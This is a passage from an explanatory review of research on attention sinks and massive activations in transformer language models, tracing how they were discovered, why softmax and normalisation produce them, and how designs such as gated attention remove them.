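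The same pattern had already appeared in GPT-2, which reads text from left to right. In April 2019, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) reported that many heads put all their attention on the first token, apparently when the property they detect was missing from the text. Vig suggested that the model might benefit from "a dedicated null position" to receive this attention. He thought this would make the model easier to interpret but wasn't sure it would improve performance. Two months later, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reported that, on average, 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token, and over 97% in some heads.

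Vig and Belinkov then excluded this attention from their analysis because it was uninformative. Many others did the same with BERT's special tokens. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on the model, warned that conclusions drawn only from attention between words might be unjustified if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. The review also described a measure that accounts for the length of the vector each attention weight multiplies. Special tokens receive less attention by this measure, because a large weight on a short vector adds little to the output.

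### What happened when the first tokens were gone

The sink became a practical problem when engineers tried to run language models on very long texts. A model that writes one token at a time stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text. An obvious way to limit it is window attention, which keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. This should reduce quality only slightly, because a token thousands of words back should rarely matter for the next word.

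Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models using window attention predicted text much worse as soon as the first tokens dropped out of the cache. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

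To test whether the first four tokens carried important information about the book, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks. The perplexity was 5.60, so nearly all of the benefit came from having tokens in those positions rather than from what they meant.

In a second experiment on 400,000 tokens of books, they varied how many initial tokens they kept while holding the total cache size constant.

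| Model | Recent tokens only | With the first token | With the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Falcon and Pythia got worse but remained usable, while Llama-2 and MPT failed. One token was enough to repair three of the four models, and only Llama-2-7B clearly needed more. Xiao and colleagues think that models use several sinks when their training examples don't all start with the same token. Llama-2's developers added a start marker before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

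They tested this by training small models of 160 million parameters, one of them with an extra learned token at the start of every training example. That model's perplexity was 18.01 with only the extra token and recent text in the cache, and 1,235 when the token was removed. An ordinary model needed to keep two initial tokens to reach 18.05. Training with a dedicated sink token therefore did concentrate the role in one place, and it didn't hurt performance on ordinary benchmarks.

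Keeping four initial tokens in the cache let existing models run stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22 times faster per token than recomputing the window at each step. The models still could not use anything that had left the cache.

### Weight that has nowhere else to go

Xiao and colleagues attributed the sink to the softmax function. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot ignore every token when none is relevant, but it can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is short.

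Suppose that a head has 1,000 irrelevant tokens to choose from, all with logit 0, and one sink with logit $s$. The sink's weight is

$$a_{\mathrm{sink}} = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 1000}$$

For the sink to take 90% of the weight, $e^s$ must equal 9,000, so $s$ must be about 9.1. Each irrelevant token then gets a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.001. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is a tenth of what it would be without the sink. The head can still respond to a relevant token, since one with a logit of 11.4 would take 90% of the total weight.

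The same numbers show why removing the sink is harmful. The sum in the denominator falls from 10,000 to 1,000, so every remaining weight becomes ten times larger. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream now adds ten times as much, and this happens in many heads and layers at once. Later blocks then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

Value vectors at sinks tend to be short. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the sinks in a chat version of Llama-2-7B had much smaller keys and values than other tokens. A short key can still produce a large logit if it lines up well with the queries.

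The sum-to-one rule doesn't by itself require a sink, because a head with nothing to do could also spread its weight evenly. If the value vectors were independent and had length 1, the average of 1,000 of them would have a length of about 0.03, which is close to zero. This works less well early in a text, where the average of ten vectors would have a length of about 0.3. It also fails if the value vectors share a component, because averaging doesn't cancel it. Softmax therefore makes a sink useful, but it takes experiments to find out whether training produces one.

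The most direct test is to train models without the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Gu and colleagues (2024) replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks did not appear in their models, which had up to a billion parameters. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, made the same change in a Llama-style model with 152 million parameters. The ordinary version developed a sink from the fifth layer on, while the sink was largely absent from the sigmoid version. But the sigmoid version learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. Without the rule, the size of a head's output grows with the length of the text, which can make training unstable.

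Gu and colleagues also studied when sinks form. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) summarises their finding that sinks emerge during training, at positions that depend on the training loss and the data distribution. Sinks act more like extra scores added to the softmax than like meaningful content, which fits the softmax account well and explains why they persist when the input is random tokens.

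### Why usually the first token

A head can use a token as a sink only from positions where that token is visible. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that, under a causal mask, the first token is visible to every later token, while a token in the middle is visible only to those after it. The first token therefore has more opportunities during training to become a sink.

Models with other attention masks offer a rough check. In BERT, all tokens can attend to each other, and the main sink was the separator, which is present in every input and never hidden during training. In NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, the decoder can attend to the whole source sentence. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, report that special tokens, mainly the one marking the end of the source sentence, took between 78% and 87% of the decoder's attention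 to the source when the model translated from English into four African languages. Their figures may be unreliable, because they give the share for ordinary words as 9–17% in one place and 30–35% in another.

Diffusion language models refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, so no token has the special visibility that the first token has in ordinary language models. In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these models have sinks too, but that the sinks move from step to step, whereas those of ordinary language models stay in place. They cite Rulli and colleagues (2025), who hid the strongest sinks from diffusion models and saw only small drops in performance. Softmax seems to explain why sinks exist, and the causal mask helps explain why the same token remains the sink.

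Li and colleagues proposed a more specific reason for the first token's role. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output in the first layers is its own value vector, while every later token's output is an average of several value vectors. Averaging $n$ independent values divides their variance by $n$, so the first token's output varies much more than the others'. In Llama-2-7B, this difference persists through the rest of the attention block and strongly activates a few neurons in the following feed-forward block. These neurons add very large values to the first token's residual stream, and in the next layer its key aligns with the queries of many heads.

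They tested this by changing the mask of an ordinary token at index 10 so that it could attend only to itself, while later tokens could still attend to it. The token became a new sink. A sink also formed when they left the mask unchanged but amplified the difference between the token's attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not produce one. These interventions are good evidence that a lack of averaging can cause a sink in this model, and that the position itself isn't what matters.

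The same explanation accounts for a strange failure. Yona and colleagues (2025) studied why language models asked to repeat one word many times often drift into unrelated text, and linked it to the mechanism behind attention sinks. If every token in a passage has the same value vector $\mathbf{v}$, then any set of weights that sums to one gives

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}$$

Averaging identical vectors returns the same vector, so a repeated token can get the same attention output as if it stood alone at the start of a text. A start marker or an instruction before the repeated word changes the average, but its share of the average shrinks as the repetitions accumulate. Li and colleagues argue that long repetitions therefore trigger the neurons that normally respond to the first token. The model then treats ordinary words in the middle of the text as sinks.

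This account does not explain every sink. Wong and colleagues searched eleven families of models and found what they call secondary sinks in several versions of Qwen, but not in Llama 3.1 or CodeLlama. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text looked ordinary until layer 22, where the feed-forward block turned their vectors towards the first token's. The three tokens then began to attract attention, though less than the first token does, and some stopped after a few layers.

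Secondary sinks appear around the depth where the first token's share of attention is lowest. Wong and colleagues suggest that they may compensate for this low share, but the only evidence is that the two coincide. Secondary sinks also became more common in Qwen models after additional training on mathematics. The first-layer account can't explain how they start, because they occur thousands of positions into a text, where attention has averaged over all the earlier tokens.

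### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned bias $\mathbf{b}$ to every query. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ therefore contains two parts, leaving out the scaling:

$$(\mathbf{q}_i + \mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{k}_j = \mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j + \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j$$

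The term $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j$ is the same for every query token. If it is large for the first token, every later token will tend to attend to that token regardless of its meaning.

The term is large because of how GPT-2 represents position. The model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with extreme values in three of the 768 coordinates. The key matrices convert this signal into keys that line up with the query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing the model as it ran on 300 short texts from English, mathematics and computer code. They measured the average attention in layers 4 to 11 from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position.

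| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

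The texts were 40 tokens long, so evenly spread attention would give a value of about 0.03. Replacing the position vector removed the sink, while erasing the token had almost no effect. The other changes left a weaker sink, so additional mechanisms must contribute.

This account is convincing for one small model, but it can't be the general explanation, because many later models have no query biases. Other researchers have also found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in transformers without explicit position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must produce sinks in different ways. They suggest that training produces sinks using whatever components are available, so removing one component may not prevent them.

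Work on newer models also suggests that sinks form in different ways. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, studied models in which the sink appears at different layers for different prompts. They predicted whether a sink was about to form more accurately when they considered both the current attention and how the variation between token vectors was distributed across directions. The signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink formed. They then learned edits to that distribution and compared them with random edits of the same size. The learned edits weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The changes were small, and the direction of the edit was learned separately for each model, so the results show that the state before a sink forms matters but don't identify a common mechanism.

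### Whether a model needs a sink

If sinks keep emerging in new ways during training, they probably do something useful. Barbero and colleagues (2025) argued that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention block adds a blend of other tokens' vectors to every token's vector, so the vectors in a deep model could become too similar to tell apart.

Suppose, as a simplification, that there is no causal mask and that each layer adds one tenth of the average vector to every token. The part that all tokens share grows by 10% per layer, while the differences between tokens stay the same. After 32 layers, the shared part is about 21 times as large. Normalisation then shrinks the whole vector before the next block, including the differences. If a sink with a zero value vector receives 90% of the attention, the shared part grows by only 1% per layer, or about 37% over all 32 layers.

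The over-mixing account predicts stronger sinks where there is more mixing to restrain. Barbero and colleagues reported stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They also described a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text. The over-mixing and no-op accounts are compatible, since a head that does nothing also mixes nothing. The no-op account concerns what a single head needs to do its job, while the over-mixing account concerns what happens to the whole model if too many heads stay active.

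Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turned the no-op idea into a theorem. The proof concerns an artificial task modelled on heads like the one in Gemma. Each input starts with a fixed start token, followed by tokens with random contents, one of which is marked as the trigger. At the trigger's position $t$, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero:

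$$\mathbf{y}_i = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{t-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{t}\mathbf{x}_k & \text{if } i = t\\[2mm] \mathbf{0} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

By the theorem, a model with one softmax attention layer must form a sink if its worst-case error is small enough. For any threshold below 1, a sufficiently accurate model must give the start token at least that much attention at every position except the trigger's, on almost all inputs.

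A short input shows why. Suppose the second token, with content $\mathbf{z}$, is not the trigger, and it attends to itself with weight 0.1 and to the start token with weight 0.9. The output must be almost zero. The full proof rules out the possibility that the two contributions cancel, so the value vector of $\mathbf{z}$ must be almost zero too. But if the next token is the trigger, the model has to output an average that includes $\mathbf{z}$, and it can't recover $\mathbf{z}$ from a value vector that is almost zero. The start token avoids this conflict because its content never has to appear in the output, so its value vector can be zero.

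The theorem's main strength is that it does not depend on how the model was trained. It also covers attention formulas other than softmax, provided that the weights always add up to at least some positive amount and that adding a token never increases the weight on another. By contrast, Ran-Milo constructed a solution without a sink using ReLU attention, in which all the weights can be zero at once. As the theory predicts, small trained softmax models put nearly all their attention on the start token when there was no trigger, while small trained ReLU models put almost none there and solved the task about as well.

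The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for language models. Its models have no feed-forward blocks, and their inputs explicitly label the start token and the trigger. The theorem also uses a worst-case standard of error, which rules out the even spreading described earlier because that gives small outputs only on long texts. A language model can tolerate small errors if they rarely affect its predictions. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only at one position in at least one layer, while sinks have been observed across most heads of real models. In one trained model with four layers of four heads, a head in the last layer had no sink.

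The proof also may not count as a prediction, because Ran-Milo designed the task to resemble heads that other researchers had already described, and Guo and colleagues had reported in 2024 that ReLU attention eliminates sinks. The proof explains known results more rigorously and identifies a condition under which a sink is unavoidable. No one yet knows how many heads in a language model meet that condition.

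### Giving attention another way to do nothing

Sinks make models harder to compress and their attention patterns harder to interpret, so engineers have practical reasons to avoid them. If sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing, a design that offers a simpler way should eliminate the sinks.

In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero, so its logit is always 0. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way and found that it still relied on its initial tokens. With one initial position kept, its perplexity was 19.90, compared with 18.01 for the model with a learned sink token. This may be because raising one logit is easier to learn than lowering many. To leave 90% of its weight unused among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, a head would have to push all their logits down to about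 −9.1.

A learned sink term addresses this by replacing the 1 with a number that each head can adjust:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(\beta) + \sum_n \exp(s_{in})}$$

If $\beta$ is 9.1, a head facing 1,000 irrelevant tokens discards 90% of its attention without needing a real token as a sink. OpenAI used a term of this kind in its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Yang and Song still studied first-position sinks in gpt-oss, so the learned term has apparently not replaced them entirely. Real sink tokens may remain useful because their logits can change with the query, whereas the learned term is fixed for each head.

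Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and adds a switch after it. In the version that Qiu and colleagues (2025) favoured, the model computes a gate from the current token's normalised vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ and multiplies the head's output by it:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sigma(W_g\mathbf{x}_i)\odot\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$$

The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, so a gate near zero turns the head off regardless of where it attends. Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that the gate improved performance and left little or no sink in models with up to 15 billion parameters. This finding strongly supports the no-op account, because the gate removes the need for a sink while keeping the sum-to-one rule. Alibaba then used gated attention in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025.

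Li and colleagues also tried keeping softmax but rescaling each head's output to a standard size before combining the heads. Sinks became much weaker, and the average validation loss across four training runs fell from 2.781 to 2.742. They had expected this because the rescaling removes the first token's unusual variance. But the rescaling also prevents a head from making its output small by attending to a token with a short value vector. If doing nothing were essential to these models, the change should have hurt them. The result doesn't refute the no-op account, because the models had only 152 million parameters and a head could still produce a constant output for later blocks to cancel. It does suggest that the benefit of a sink can be modest or available by other means.

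### A null option that designers already knew about

Wong and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with first identifying attention sinks, and Myrzakhan and colleagues credit them with first identifying sinks in language models. Xiao and colleagues coined the term in 2023, but Vig had described the same behaviour in GPT-2 in 2019 and suggested the remedy that Xiao and colleagues later tested. These earlier reports were observations of trained models, so a real prediction would have to date from before 2019.

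Some designers had already seen that attention needs a way to select nothing. In 2017, Lu and colleagues built an image-captioning system that attended to regions of a picture. Words such as "of" don't correspond to anything in the picture, so the researchers added an option called the visual sentinel, which competed with the image regions in the same softmax and let the system rely on information it already had about the sentence. The standard attention module in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has a similar option called add_zero_attn. It appends a key and a value made of zeros, which is equivalent to adding 1 to the softmax's denominator.

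The argument for attention sinks could have been made once Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in 2017. A head with a specialised job will often have nothing to do, but softmax still forces it to attend to something. A token that is always present could absorb that attention. However, Lu and colleagues treated such a null option as something a designer had to supply, and nobody seems to have concluded that a model without one would make its own from an ordinary token.

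Researchers had reasonable grounds for not drawing that conclusion. A head could spread its attention evenly, or later blocks could cancel unwanted output, and the softmax formula doesn't show which solution training will produce. Researchers also hoped that attention weights would reveal which tokens were relevant to a model's output, so they had little reason to expect most of the weight to carry no information. When the sink appeared, it looked like a nuisance, and leaving it out made the remaining patterns easier to read.

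Attention sinks therefore belong in the "unassembled" grade, and the missing step was shorter than for superposition. The failure of window attention was more clearly avoidable. If the first token takes 57% of the attention, as Vig and Belinkov had measured in GPT-2, then deleting it more than doubles every other weight. Anyone who combined that published figure with the softmax formula could have expected window attention to hurt performance, though not that perplexity would rise by half in Falcon and by a factor of several hundred in Llama-2.

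## A few activations thousands of times larger than the rest

In many language models, the token that receives most of the attention also has by far the largest activations in the residual stream. Researchers first encountered these activations as an obstacle to other work and only later connected them with attention sinks.

Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few channels of GPT-2 (single coordinates of its residual stream) reached extreme values. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit them with the first observation of this kind. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) showed that BERT depends on such channels. Disabling a few of them changed less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters but badly disrupted its performance. They found such channels in six models of the BERT family and in four other transformers, although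 the damage from disabling them varied. They attributed the effect to learned scales and biases that were both large in the same channel throughout the model.

Engineers ran into outliers when they tried to compress language models. An eight-bit number can take only 256 values, which a simple scheme spaces evenly between the largest magnitude in a list and its negative. If a vector has one entry of 60 and the rest are around 0.2, the spacing is about 0.47, so every entry below 0.24 rounds to zero and its information is lost. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) linked these outliers to model size and showed that eight-bit compression works well only if it accounts for them. Their method keeps the outlier channels at higher precision and compresses the rest.

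Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token, have outliers too. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced blemishes in these models' feature maps to patches with unusually long vectors, mostly in uninformative parts of the background. They proposed that the model reuses these patches for internal computation. The blemishes disappeared when they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later identified neurons that create the long vectors and showed that editing those neurons' activations has a similar effect without retraining.

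### Values that the model cannot do without

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the phenomenon its present name. It counts a value in the residual stream as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. Because the threshold of 100 is absolute, a model can have no massive activations. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead uses a purely relative cutoff, labeling the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, so every model has some by definition.

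| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 468 | 0.3 |

For a short sentence, a layer of Llama-2-7B outputs about 40,000 values, at most four of which are massive. Compressing all the values to eight bits with a single scale would leave only about a hundred above zero.

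The massive activations of Llama-2-7B are in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B, they occur only at the first token. Mixtral also has them at words such as "and" and "of". The size of these activations barely depends on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest value in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested whether these values matter by setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear. Llama-2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and Llama-2-7B's became infinite. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts, both models' perplexity stayed the same to two decimal places. The models therefore depend on these values but not on their variation from text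 to text, and Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations work like fixed biases.

They also argued that massive activations are different from the outliers in Dettmers and colleagues' work. An outlier feature is a channel with large values at many tokens, while a massive activation is a single value at one token. Using Dettmers and colleagues' criteria, they found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of them in the channels with massive activations. But in a 2026 study, Shangwen Sun and colleagues credit Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations in large language models. The definitions differ, but the two kinds of outlier may still share a cause.

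Massive activations affect attention from the next layer on. In Llama-2-7B, most attention goes to the tokens that hold them. If $C$ is the set of those tokens, a head's output at position $i$ has two parts:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j = \sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$$

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the sum over $C$ was nearly the same at every position and similar across texts. A head that attends mostly to the tokens in $C$ therefore adds a nearly constant vector.

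If the model creates massive activations to produce this constant, it shouldn't need them when the constant is available some other way. Three small GPT-2 models were trained to test this. One had an extra learned key and value, belonging to no token, in every attention head, and it developed no massive activations. The standard model and a model with a dedicated sink token both developed them. All three performed equally well. This is good evidence that massive activations serve attention in GPT-2, though the experiment covered only one small model size.

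Registers seem to do the same job. In the largest DINOv2 image model with registers, the massive activations appear in only one of the four registers. Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced the values of all the registers in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. Image classification accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and in three smaller versions it changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. This counts against Darcet and colleagues' idea that registers collect information about the whole image, at least for classification.

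Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a vision transformer has massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found them in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 but not in MAE, which has the same architecture but was trained differently. MAE instead had one channel with large values at every token.

### How a spike forms and disappears

Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced massive activations, which they call spikes, through Llama and Qwen models. Llama-2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The spikes first appear at block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer. Before that, the tokens that will hold them have activations of ordinary size.

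A gated feed-forward block multiplies two projections of its input. For the tokens that spike, the SiLU function in this block changes its input very little, so the block's output in channel $k$ is approximately

$$F_k(\mathbf{x}) \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^{\top}S_k\,\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, $D_{ki}$ is an entry of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and the symmetric matrix $S_k$ combines all these weights. Any symmetric matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength. In most channels no direction stands out. In the spike channels, one direction $\mathbf{s}$ is far stronger than the others. If $\mathbf{s}$ has length 1 and its strength is $\lambda_k$, then

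$$F_k(\mathbf{x}) \approx \lambda_k(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2 = \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{s}$. The factor $d$ appears because normalisation gives $\mathbf{x}$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose $d$ is 4,096 and $\lambda_k$ is 2. A token with $\cos\theta = 0.5$ produces an output of 2,048. A token pointing in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 and produces an output of about 2. The first token's output is about a thousand times larger, although its cosine is only 32 times larger. Because the spike channels share nearly the same direction $\mathbf{s}$, they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

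The first token lines up with $\mathbf{s}$ because it can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to whatever token comes first, and training shapes this map to turn the token towards $\mathbf{s}$. Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed every entry of Llama-2-7B's vocabulary in first position, and 99.65% produced spikes. The share was at least 98.4% in six other models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so they can turn towards $\mathbf{s}$ in a similar way even mid-text.

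The spike then stays in the residual stream, because the values most later blocks add to its channels are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Block 62 of Llama-2-7B adds large values of the opposite sign, which returns the stream to its usual range. Without this cancellation, the final normalisation would shrink the other information the model needs to predict the next token.

In between, every block reads the stream through normalisation. Suppose that a token's vector has 4,096 entries, of which two are 1,000 and the rest are close to 1. Its length is

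$$\sqrt{2 \times 1000^2 + 4094 \times 1^2} \approx 1416$$

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by $64/1416$, or about 0.045. The two spikes become about 45, and the other 4,094 entries become about 0.045. These small entries contain almost everything that distinguishes this token from others, but they account for only 0.2% of the vector's squared length. The next block therefore receives almost the same input for any two tokens with the same spikes. The first token gets nearly the same key in every text, so a head whose queries line up with that key has a reliable attention sink.

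Doubling the two spikes to 2,000 barely changes their normalised values, because the vector's length doubles too. Once the spikes dominate the vector, making them larger has little further effect on the next block's input.

Zeru Shi and colleagues found a similar sequence in Qwen3-4B, but with a larger role for normalisation. The learned scale in the normalisation just before layer 7's feed-forward block enlarges the first token's activations much more than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward block then amplifies the difference. Masking some of the channels with large scales before attention weakened the sinks and slightly improved scores on several tests, which suggests that the model doesn't need a completely fixed vector.

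### Training models without the spike

The step-by-step account describes models that already have spikes. To find out what causes them, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They recorded each model's largest activation and its sink ratio, roughly the share of attention heads in which the first token acts as a sink.

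Two of the changes concern normalisation. Sandwich normalisation also rescales the output of each block before adding it to the stream:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{h})))$$

This limits how much a single block can add. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with an S-shaped function that acts on each channel separately, so a huge value in one channel cannot shrink the others.

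| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
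| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The clearest evidence that sinks don't require spikes comes from the DynamicTanh model. Its spike was 25 times smaller than the baseline's, but it had more sinks and about the same perplexity. The first token was still a sink, but a different mechanism made it one.

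The sandwich result is less conclusive than it looks, because a spike of 520 could still provide a nearly constant vector. If the other 4,095 entries are close to 1, the spike makes up about 98% of the squared length after normalisation. The version with a largest activation of 92 is better evidence, since its sink ratio fell only slightly.

Large spikes don't guarantee sinks either. When the loss covered only positions at least 1,024 tokens into a text, the largest activation was ten times the baseline's, but the sink ratio fell to 13.0%. Shangwen Sun and colleagues take this to mean that sinks mainly help a head attend to nearby words rather than distant text. It is unclear why the spikes grew, since spikes that existed only to create sinks should have shrunk along with them.

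Spikes and sinks both almost disappeared in models with a gate that can turn a head off for the current token, but remained when the gate had the same setting for every input. In the standard design, the need to turn heads off therefore seems to encourage both spikes and sinks, while the type of normalisation affects whether training produces a spike to meet that need.

Large activations can form without the quadratic amplifier. Models with linear feed-forward blocks, or with attention blocks only, still developed activations above 600, but over several layers. The gated feed-forward block explains why the spike in Llama is so sudden and large.

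These experiments are compatible with Mingjie Sun and colleagues' finding that zeroing a few values ruins a model, because the later blocks of a trained model have learned to work with the spike. A model trained under a different design never comes to depend on it. Ablation can therefore show that a finished model relies on a mechanism, but not that the task requires that mechanism.

### How the other explanations fit together

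The amplifier account explains how spikes arise, so it is compatible with the account of spikes as fixed biases, which describes what they do. Shangwen Sun and colleagues take a similar view of the spikes' role, calling them implicit parameters. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, argues that spikes and sinks together prevent excessive mixing between tokens. This would give the fixed values a purpose without changing the account of how they form.

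*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of the amplifier account. The account assumes that SiLU barely changes its input, but this was approximately true in only one of the six models they studied, Llama-2-7B. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trace the spike to a single channel of the feed-forward block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one example, while no other channel at that token exceeded 2.

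They tested this by giving the block random inputs. When the largest value was in channel 894, the output had massive activations. When it was in channel 0 or 1742, the output had none. They also proved that if the value $x$ of one input channel becomes very large and positive, the output approaches

$$\mathbf{y} \approx x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$$

where $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ is the direction in which neuron $j$ writes to the residual stream. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is zero unless the gate of neuron $j$ opens for positive $x$. In Llama-3.2-1B, one neuron accounts for almost the whole sum, and it writes mainly to the spike channels.

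Both accounts describe quadratic growth along one direction, which for Mao and colleagues is a single channel. They differ on whether the input's sign matters. The formula $\lambda_k(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$ gives the same output for $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$, but the spike appeared when Mao and colleagues set channel 894 to 25 and not when they set it to −25. SiLU blocks one sign, so their account fits this model better.

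Their claim that the channel controls the spike needs some qualification. When they set the channel to any value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, the first token still drew about 89% of the attention in the next block. A sink therefore doesn't require a high value in this channel, perhaps because other channels can still trigger the block or because a much smaller spike is enough. At −7.5 and below, the first token's share fell to about 46%. Evenly spread attention would give it about 29% in a ten-token sentence, so some of that share would remain without a sink.

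Neither account explains why the spikes occur in single channels, even though the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah pointed out this conflict between theory and trained models in 2023 and tentatively attributed it to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models.

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the coordinate system matters during training even if the architecture doesn't depend on it. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, Kaul and colleagues (2024) developed the variant OrthoAdam in response to a similar explanation. The optimiser account is compatible with the amplifier, since Adam could favour certain channels and a feed-forward block could then write large values to them. The 7B experiments can't show whether Adam is responsible because they varied its settings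 without replacing it.

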